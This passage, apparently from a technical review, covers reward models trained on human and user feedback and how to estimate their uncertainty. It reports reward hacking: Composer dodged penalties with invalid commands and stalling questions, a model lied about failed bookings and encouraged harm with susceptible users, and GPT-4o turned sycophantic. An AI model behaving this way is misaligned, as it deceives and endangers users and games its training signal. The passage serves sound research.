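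On real conversations, the judge chose the apparently fixed answer 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This result is less reliable because the automatic measure of whether an answer was fixed agreed poorly with human checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study also tested revision rather than training.

If the argument also holds for training, filters like Jin and colleagues' may discard some of the most useful examples, those that correct errors the reward model cannot detect. Even so, their filters evidently did more good than harm overall.

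### Training on users' reactions in deployed products

Some companies train directly on what users do with a model's output. The code editor Cursor suggests edits, which programmers accept by pressing the Tab key. Unlike a chatbot answer that nobody copies, almost every suggestion gets a clear verdict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

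0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, 2.3% more of its edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. At first the company discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it would probably fail. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions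 to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether an answer would get one. Only about 0.1% of answers do, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, without correcting for how often satisfied users leave one.

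The predictor worked well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested it on live traffic:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
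|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had given no sign of leaving. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the scores together.

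### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published its explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may each have contributed to the problem when combined. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift.

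OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 1.5 points lower on predicted thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With weights of 0.5 each, it trails by 0.25, so the policy learns to flatter even though both signals still give the answers the same scores as before.

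OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which give it to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

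OpenAI's caution about the cause seems justified, because it reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Other training data can also reward agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics questions that they had judged correctly. When the user suggested a different answer, the reward models switched to it between 25% and 87% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings on the role of preference training as mixed. It attributes this partly to the common practice of measuring how often a model changes its answer under pressure, which also depends on how confident the model was in its original answer.

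### Random noise and a steady preference for agreement

Composer's training signal is noisy, according to Jackson and colleagues, so they use large batches of data. This works because random errors partly cancel when many user reactions are averaged, and the uncertainty about the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions.

Like the annotators' bias towards flattery in the earlier example, a consistent preference among users for agreeable answers does not cancel. Suppose users ask for comments on a flawed business plan. A flattering answer gets a thumbs-up from 70% of those who rate it, and an honest one from 60%. A year later, the same people would rate the honest answer 10 points higher. The predictor's estimate of the flattering answer's lead would develop like this:

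| Ratings per answer | Estimated lead of the flattering answer | 95% margin of error | Lead on later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | ± 13 | −10 points |
| 10,000 | 10 points | ± 1.3 | −10 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10 points | ± 0.13 | −10 points |

With 100 ratings, the predictor could report that it was unsure which answer users preferred, but with a million it is almost certain. That certainty is justified for predicting ratings. The predictor is also well calibrated, since 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of a thumbs-up receive one. A reward model's reported uncertainty therefore doesn't reveal the mistake here, which is using thumbs-up ratings as a measure of what people would want on reflection.

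The raw probabilities from Meta's predictor are far too high, because hearts were a hundred times more common in its training data than in real use. Dividing the odds by about 111 would correct that, but the predictor would still give higher scores to messages containing "bye", because users really did give those messages more hearts.

A live test scored by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same bias as a reward model trained on them, so it won't reveal that bias. To detect it, a developer needs a measure that doesn't share the bias, such as expert review or a question to users some time later. Whether a suggested edit stays in the code is somewhat closer to such a measure than whether the programmer accepted it.

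The bias can also be concentrated among a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users disliked hearing that a booking had failed, the model learned to claim it had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence with users who responded well to encouragement.

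In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and behaved normally with the other 98%. This behaviour would be hard to see in an average over all users. If harmful encouragement raised the thumbs-up rate among the 2% from 30% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by only 1.2 points, and a live test would show a small improvement.

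The users in this study were language models following the researchers' instructions, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The results do cast doubt on some obvious remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

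## Estimating what the reward model does not know: ensembles and Bayesian heads

A reward model trained on a million ratings gives precise scores to the kinds of answer that users rated, but its score for an unfamiliar kind may be little more than a guess. Developers mainly estimate this epistemic uncertainty either by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores disagree, or by training one model and calculating how tightly the data constrains its parameters.

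### Four kinds of ensemble

The members of an ensemble all score the same response. The average serves as the reward r, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty u:

r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ).

Suppose five ensemble members score a familiar response at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an unfamiliar one at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both responses get a mean reward of 1, but the uncertainty, measured as the sample standard deviation, is 0.16 for the familiar response and 1.6 for the unfamiliar one.

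The most direct method is to fine-tune K complete reward models with different random seeds. This takes K times as much compute for training and scoring, and K times as much memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so five of them need 70 gigabytes, on top of the policy and the other networks that PPO keeps in memory.

An ensemble needs much less compute if its members share one backbone, the large language model that turns a prompt and response into an embedding. The developer freezes the backbone and trains K small heads, each of which converts the embedding into a score. Scoring a new response takes only one pass through the backbone, and the heads add almost no compute. But all the heads receive the same embedding, so they can differ only in how they convert it into a score.

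Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the embeddings differ too. It keeps each large weight matrix of the backbone fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. A rank-32 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 1.6% as many parameters as the matrix. An ensemble of K adapters therefore takes little storage, but scoring a response still takes K passes through the backbone.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, score the response K times with different units switched off, and treat the K scores as an ensemble. *RewardUQ* describes a version for policies trained with DPO, where the reward is a multiple of log(π/π_ref), the quantity that the KL penalty averages. It applies dropout just before the final layer, so only that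 layer has to run K times.

The spread that dropout produces has a weak connection to the amount of data. Take the simplest case, a reward that adds up features zᵢ multiplied by learned weights θᵢ. If dropout removes each feature with probability q and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the reward is

q/(1 − q) · Σ θᵢ² zᵢ².

This formula doesn't include the number of training comparisons. If the data never covered a feature, its weight may still be close to zero. Removing the feature would then change almost nothing, so the method would report almost no uncertainty about it.

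### Keeping the members different and their scores comparable

*RewardUQ* adds two penalties to the loss of each ensemble member. One keeps the members different by charging each of them for moving away from its own random starting weights:

(λ/d) · |θ_k − θ_k,start|²,

where d is the number of weights and λ sets the strength.

Suppose three heads start with weights of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 on a feature that never varies in the training data. The penalty holds the weights there, so the heads' scores for any response with that feature differ, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Ordinary weight decay, a common setting in training software, would instead pull all three weights towards zero. All three heads would then give the feature no value, although the training data contain no evidence about it.

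Where there is data, it outweighs the penalty and shrinks the initial spread. Data that pulls three times as strongly as the penalty leaves a quarter of that spread, and data that pulls 99 times as strongly leaves 1%.

The other penalty keeps scores centred near zero. Without it, one member could score a pair at 2 and 1 while another scores it at 12 and 11. The Bradley-Terry loss treats these the same, but the standard deviation of the better response's score is 7.1. The penalty is proportional to

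(r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

which is 9 for the scores of 2 and 1, and 529 for 12 and 11. It is zero for 0.5 and −0.5, which keep the gap of 1. If both members move to these scores, the false disagreement disappears. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says that developers often overlook it.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

An early test of ensembles gave discouraging results. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new random final layer and fine-tuned all the weights of every copy on people's comparisons of summaries. To make the copies differ further, they dropped a random half of the comparisons for each copy and gave the other half double weight.

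The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred it about 70% of the time. But this calibration is measured across many pairs, so it doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

To measure errors directly, the researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its preference probability for each pair as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. They ranked the pairs by how much the ensemble members disagreed and, separately, by how far the average prediction was from the oracle's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the error ranking. Labelling the pairs with the most disagreement improved the reward model no faster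 than labelling random ones.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. Fine-tuning works with little data because it changes the pretrained model only slightly, but for the same reason the fine-tuned copies stay similar and make similar mistakes. They thought that thousands of members might be enough, and suggested imitating such an ensemble with a hypermodel, which generates many sets of parameters from random inputs and is closely related to epistemic neural networks. But adding members drawn in the same way only makes the estimate of the existing spread more precise, and any error that the existing copies all inherit will probably appear in the new ones too.

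*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* later supported their explanation by showing that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently, and that the pretraining seed strongly influences the resulting policy. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning doesn't capture this source of variation. Separate pretraining takes far more compute and doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which policies still exploited all the separately pretrained members at once.

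Other researchers looked for ways to get useful disagreement with less compute. According to the same review, ensembles of LoRA adapters improved best-of-N selection about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles that varied only the last layer helped little. Some researchers also penalized similarity between the adapters, because those trained without the penalty were too alike.

### The Bayesian linear head

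A Bayesian head has one set of weights and derives the uncertainty about them from the comparisons in the training data, rather than relying on random starting points to produce disagreement.

The reward is a weighted sum of the features in the embedding, r = θ · z. Before seeing any labels, the developer assumes that each weight follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, called the prior. For a labelled pair, write d for the difference between the two embeddings, chosen minus rejected. The Bradley-Terry model gives the label a probability of σ(θ · d). Bayes' rule combines the prior with the labels, and the logarithm of the result is

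log posterior(θ) = Σ log σ(θ · d) − (λ/2) · |θ|² + constant.

The best single estimate, θ*, is the peak of this function, and ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds it. The exact shape of the posterior around the peak has no simple formula, so developers use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell curve. The slope at the peak is zero, so close to the peak

log posterior(θ) ≈ log posterior(θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

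where the matrix H measures how sharply the function curves downwards in each direction. The right-hand side is the logarithm of a bell curve with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. Differentiating the log posterior twice gives

H = λI + Σ w · d dᵀ, with w = p(1 − p),

where I is the identity matrix and p is the model's predicted preference for that pair. The reward of a new response is a weighted sum of bell-shaped quantities, so it follows a bell curve too, and its standard deviation is

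u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

For example, suppose the two features are whether a response includes a worked example and whether it cites a source, with λ = 1 and every w set to 1. The responses differ by one unit in only the first feature in 99 training pairs, and in only the second in 3 pairs. Then H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4.

| Worked example | Source | Variance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
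| 1 | 0 | 1/100 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/4 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 3 | 9/4 | 1.5 |

The uncertainty is five times as large along the rare feature, and it grows when a response goes further in that direction than the training examples did. Twelve more comparisons of responses with and without a source would halve that uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.25, while twelve more on worked examples would lower the uncertainty for that feature only from 0.1 to 0.094.

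Applying the same formula to the difference between two responses' embeddings gives the uncertainty about the gap between their rewards. If both responses cite a source and only one has a worked example, the citation, which is the rare feature, cancels out and the uncertainty about the gap is 0.1.

*RewardUQ* sets every w to 1 because this lets developers add new pairs to H without recomputing the old ones. The correct weight is at most 0.25, when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and falls to 0.01 when it gives one response a 99% chance. The shortcut therefore makes the uncertainty at most half its correct value wherever the data outweighs the prior. Multiplying every u by a constant can correct the average error but not the differences between pairs. The shortcut also makes H depend only on which responses people compared, so a hundred unanimous labels reduce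 the uncertainty as much as a hundred contradictory ones.

The method adds little memory or computation. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, H⁻¹ takes up 67 megabytes, and each new response requires one pass through the backbone and about 17 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the backbone's computation. Like small heads, the method depends on a good backbone, and *RewardUQ* finds that both work better when the backbone has already been trained as a reward model.

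### Uncertainty from the last layer of an existing reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use almost the same formula. It works with any reward model that a developer has already trained:

u(z) = b · √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), with M = λI + Σ (z_chosen z_chosenᵀ + z_rejected z_rejectedᵀ).

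They prove that, with a chosen probability, the true reward lies within this distance of the estimate, plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice they tune b by trial and error. So u ranks responses by how reliable their reward estimates are, but it doesn't give a calibrated margin of error.

M is built from the embeddings of single responses and H from the differences within pairs, so they can give very different uncertainties. Suppose one feature of the embedding is 1 for French and 0 for English, and 100 training pairs consist of a French prompt with two French responses, while all other pairs are in English. With λ and b both equal to 1, the 200 French responses bring the uncertainty from M along this feature down to 1/√201 ≈ 0.07. The uncertainty from H stays at 1, because the two responses in each pair share a language and so don't differ in this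 feature. If the policy starts answering English questions in French, the uncertainty from H is the better warning, because no training pair compares a French answer with an English one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty measure rises when a policy exploits its reward model. They labelled preference data with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, flipped 30% of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy. They then ran PPO without a KL penalty to provoke as much overoptimisation as possible. On both dialogues and Reddit summaries, uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score widened.

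Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are about as large as the proxy, gave a weaker signal. On the summaries, their disagreement did not rise steadily with the error, and five models didn't help. The researchers claim no advantage for their method over three 7-billion-parameter models, which require much more compute. They also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty from a response's similarity to 2,000 training examples. It worked about as well on dialogues, but on summaries it gave a false alarm early in training, when the proxy and gold scores still agreed.

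This is an easier test than Gleave and Irving's, which required identifying the individual predictions that were wrong. Here, error and uncertainty both grew during training, so any quantity that grows with training, such as distance from the original policy, might have tracked the error too.

A comparison of trained policies gives some further support. When the researchers subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward, judges preferred the policy trained with last-layer uncertainty to the one trained with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble by 39.5% to 31% on dialogues and 64% to 26% on summaries. Part of that lead may come from the last-layer method's larger reward model, which gave more accurate rewards.

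Yang and colleagues extend the Laplace approximation from the last layer to the LoRA adapter, so that it can also reflect uncertainty about the embedding. After training the reward model in the usual way, they calculate g, the gradient of each new response's reward with respect to the adapter weights, and use √(gᵀ H⁻¹ g) as the uncertainty. For a linear head, g is z, which gives the earlier formula.

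They tested this on a proxy with only 70 million parameters, choosing among up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When they chose by the ordinary proxy score, quality as measured by a gold model eventually declined. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the score improved the result considerably. In a separate PPO run, one overoptimised response repeats phrases like "quality and quality and ensure quality" and scores 7.1 with the proxy but −0.9 with the gold model.

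*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) applies Bayes' rule while the reward model is in use. The model infers a probability distribution for the reward from a few demonstrations in its input, so a developer can steer it towards a new criterion without retraining it.

### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, make both the features and their weights uncertain. Their model, BNRM, scores a response in three steps:

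1. A small network on top of the backbone produces a probability distribution for each of 1,024 factors, and the model draws an activation from each distribution.
2. The model draws a global weight for each factor from a second set of distributions, which all responses share.
3. The reward is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, plus a constant.

None of these numbers can be negative, so no factor can lower the reward. The prior favours small values, which should leave only a few factors active for any response and push the weights of misleading factors, such as length, towards zero. Duan and colleagues treat randomness in the activations as aleatoric uncertainty and randomness in the global weights as epistemic uncertainty.

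BNRM's training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.00001 times a penalty for departing from the priors. In a standard Bayesian derivation, the penalty on the activations would have the same weight as the loss. With such a small multiplier, training can narrow or widen the distributions almost freely, so their widths may not reflect real uncertainty. The experiments measure accuracy and policy quality, but not whether BNRM is more uncertain when it is wrong.

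The researchers trained on 40,000 pairs, with the original labels and with 25% of them flipped. With Gemma-2B as the backbone, accuracy was as follows:

| Test | Ordinary, original labels | Ordinary, 25% flipped | BNRM, original labels | BNRM, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 61.5% | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
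| RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

BNRM is more accurate in every row, and even when trained with flipped labels it scores at least 3 points higher than the ordinary model trained on the original labels. The evidence that it resists noise better is less clear. On RewardBench, flipping labels lowered BNRM's accuracy by 4.9 points and the ordinary model's by 3.4. Across these four tests and the same four with a newer backbone, BNRM lost less accuracy than the ordinary model in six of eight cases.

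The Bayesian structure may not account for all of BNRM's improvement, because Duan and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times as high as the ordinary model's. BNRM learned much faster, as expected with a higher learning rate. Its reduced reliance on length is harder to explain by the learning rate. On a test where the worse response is deliberately longer, the correlation between score and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the ordinary model. In best-of-N selection with up to 405 responses, BNRM also continued to agree with a gold model after the ordinary model's choices had begun to get worse. The method adds only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

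The results for trained policies are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues report that PPO with BNRM raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0%. But the original model's eight scores in their table average 67.5%, not 62.8%, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from a reading test and a trivia test. The other six scores rose by an average of 0.6 points. For a second policy, they report a gain of 6.6 points, but the individual scores give a gain of 0.2, and four of the five other training methods they compared have higher averages than BNRM.

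### Features that the backbone does not separate

All of these estimates depend on the embedding. Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical except that one gives the correct dosage and the other gives ten times as much. If the backbone produces the same embedding for both, say (1, 0) in the two-feature example, a Bayesian head gives both the same reward with a low uncertainty of 0.1. Because the embeddings are identical, the calculated gap between the rewards is zero, and so is its uncertainty, as if the answers were certain to be equally good. Every head in an ensemble also scores them equally, so the heads never disagree about which is better.

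More labels can't correct this while the backbone is frozen. Even if a thousand doctors all chose the correct dosage, each pair would still have d = 0, so it would add nothing to H and would not push the weights. The predicted preference would stay at 50%, and the loss at 0.69 per pair. A developer could notice that the model never learns to predict these unanimous labels, but only if the dataset contained such pairs.

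LoRA adapters and fully fine-tuned models can learn from such pairs to tell the two answers apart. Without such pairs, ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model will probably all keep treating the dosages as equivalent, and their agreement will look like confidence.

Factor 343 in BNRM shows a partial version of this problem. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what the most heavily weighted factors respond to. Factor 343 was active both for needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, and for explicit instructions for violence or crime. Its weight is positive, so it adds reward in both cases. Other factors may still distinguish the two, but estimating this factor's weight more precisely would not help, because the same weight applies to both. For the dosages, the developer would need a model with a different embedding or a check that doesn't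 use an embedding, such as looking up the dose in a medical reference.

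## Reward models that predict a distribution or an interval

Ensembles and Bayesian heads estimate epistemic uncertainty. Some reward models represent aleatoric uncertainty, such as readers' disagreement over the two necklace answers, by predicting a distribution over possible rewards for each response. The distribution should be narrow for a response that everyone finds fairly good and wide for one that half of readers love and half dislike.

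The usual choice is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If the rewards of A and B are independent draws from two such curves, the difference between them follows a bell curve too, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for each label, as it does with the Bradley-Terry model.

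### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is +3.2, but users choose the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that answer 1.39 points higher.

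With more than two responses, the outcome isn't simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on every pair, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each alternative. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Average |
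|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (over A) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (over A) | 0% (over B) | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. The 60 people in the majority could make A win by falsely claiming to like C better than B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

The researchers trained two kinds of distributional model to detect hidden context. One predicts a bell curve. The other assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values, so it can also represent rewards that cluster around two different values. Both learned from HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The criterion is hidden context because it isn't part of the reward model's input.

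The models did detect it. For the bell-curve model, differences between the predicted means accounted for 89% of the total variance in reward when the model was trained on helpfulness data alone, 77% on harmlessness data alone, and 53% on both together. The rest was variance within the predicted distributions for individual responses.

The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They scored answers by either the mean or the 1% quantile, the value that the reward has a 1% chance of falling below. For example, a harmful answer might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is helpful but dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean but the lower 1% quantile,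 at −2.7 compared with −0.2 for the refusal.

| Model trained on both criteria | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate values, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate values, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when responses were scored by the mean, so the whole benefit came from using the low quantile. Siththaranjan and colleagues also stress that the models' variance doesn't measure a shortage of data, so a narrow distribution on an unfamiliar response may be a guess.

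### What comparisons leave undetermined

If two responses' means differ by 1 and their variances are 0.5 each, the formula predicts that Φ(1/√1) = 84% of people prefer the better one. If the means differ by 2 and the variances are 2 each, it predicts Φ(2/√4), which is also 84%. Collecting more labels on this pair therefore can't show which description is right, even though the variances in the second are four times as large.

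The same holds for a whole dataset. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes none of the predicted preferences. The multiplier could also differ between prompts, like the added constant in an ordinary reward model. So a standard deviation of 2 on a poem and 1 on a recipe doesn't mean that people disagree more about the poem.

Comparing more responses to the same prompt helps only slowly. Once the zero point and the scale are fixed, two responses leave two unknowns and provide one preference rate, while three leave four unknowns and provide three rates. It takes four responses, each compared with all the others, to get as many rates as unknowns. Many datasets have just one pair per prompt. Even with four responses, any two with equal means split people 50–50 whatever their variances. A neural network can still learn something about variance by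 pooling similar responses across prompts, which is presumably how the models trained on HH-RLHF detected the mixed criteria.

Assuming independent draws can also make the model understate how much readers disagree. Suppose two long answers are identical except that one contains a typo. Some readers love both and others dislike both, but nearly everyone prefers the one without the typo. With a gap of 0.1 between the mean rewards and standard deviations of 2, the formula predicts that only 51% of readers will prefer it. To fit the near-unanimous labels, the model has to report little spread for both answers.

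Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, allow rewards to be correlated, so that a reader who likes one long answer tends to like another. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify these correlations, but asking people to pick the best of three can. Suppose A and B are nearly identical long answers, C is a short one, and all three have the same mean reward. Every pair splits 50–50. If the three rewards were independent and equally variable, each answer would win a third of the three-way choices. But if half of readers prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, C wins 50% and A and B win about 25% each.

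Three-way choices still reveal only differences between rewards. The same 50–25–25 result would appear if C's reward varied widely between people and A's and B's barely varied.

The variation can also come from the annotator rather than the response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each annotator a multiplier that depends on context. A high multiplier makes the annotator's choices follow the true reward closely, and a negative one describes someone who tends to choose the worse response. They note that these multipliers and the rewards are hard to estimate together. Doubling every reward and halving every multiplier would fit the labels equally well.

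### Overlap instead of variance

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, still learn from comparisons, but they measure uncertainty in a way that doesn't depend on the overall scale. Their model, PURM, has one head for the mean of a response's reward and another for the logarithm of its standard deviation. It keeps the Bradley-Terry sigmoid and averages it over the possible reward gaps:

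P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z follows a bell curve with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B².

This average has no simple formula, so the method estimates it from random draws of z. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. With a mean gap of 2, spread has the following effect:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
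|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.25 | 1.49 |

Spread slightly raises the loss on a correct prediction and greatly lowers it on a wrong one. Training therefore narrows the distributions on pairs that the model predicts correctly and widens them on pairs that it gets wrong. But a gap of 1.24 with no spread also gives 78%, so for a single pair the model could give the same probability by shrinking the gap instead.

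Sun and colleagues argue that a standard deviation means little by itself, because its importance depends on how far apart the means are. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions. For two bell curves it is

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap between two curves equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves it unchanged. The uncertainty u of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, and policy training uses the reward μ − λu, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

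This measure can behave oddly. Suppose all the other responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean of the new response | Standard deviation | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.52 |

For a response with an average score, a wider distribution lowers the uncertainty. A response with an extreme score counts as almost certain unless its distribution is wide. Responses that exploit a reward model often have extreme scores, so the penalty protects against them only if the model gives them a large standard deviation.

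Sun and colleagues tested the measure by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Average overlap rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell, as expected, because fully reversed labels are as consistent as correct ones. A five-member ensemble showed no such pattern. But the test doesn't show that the standard deviations are informative, because random flips also bring the mean rewards closer together, which increases overlap even if the standard deviations never change. Overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

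As a plain reward model, PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary model and 84.8% for the ensemble, which takes five times as much compute to run. In policy training, the win rate with the ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600 and then declined, and the policy became too cautious about safety. With PURM, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher than with any alternative, including the ensembles. The penalty delayed overoptimisation but did not rule it out.

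### Anchors on the scale

Another solution is to rate each response on its own. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add labels they call anchors, such as "bad", "normal" and "good", which place a response relative to two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂.

Let z₁ be the number for which Φ(z₁) equals the share of judgments above the lower threshold, and define z₂ in the same way for the upper one. Under the bell-curve model, z₁ = (μ − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (μ − τ₂)/s. These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

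s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁.

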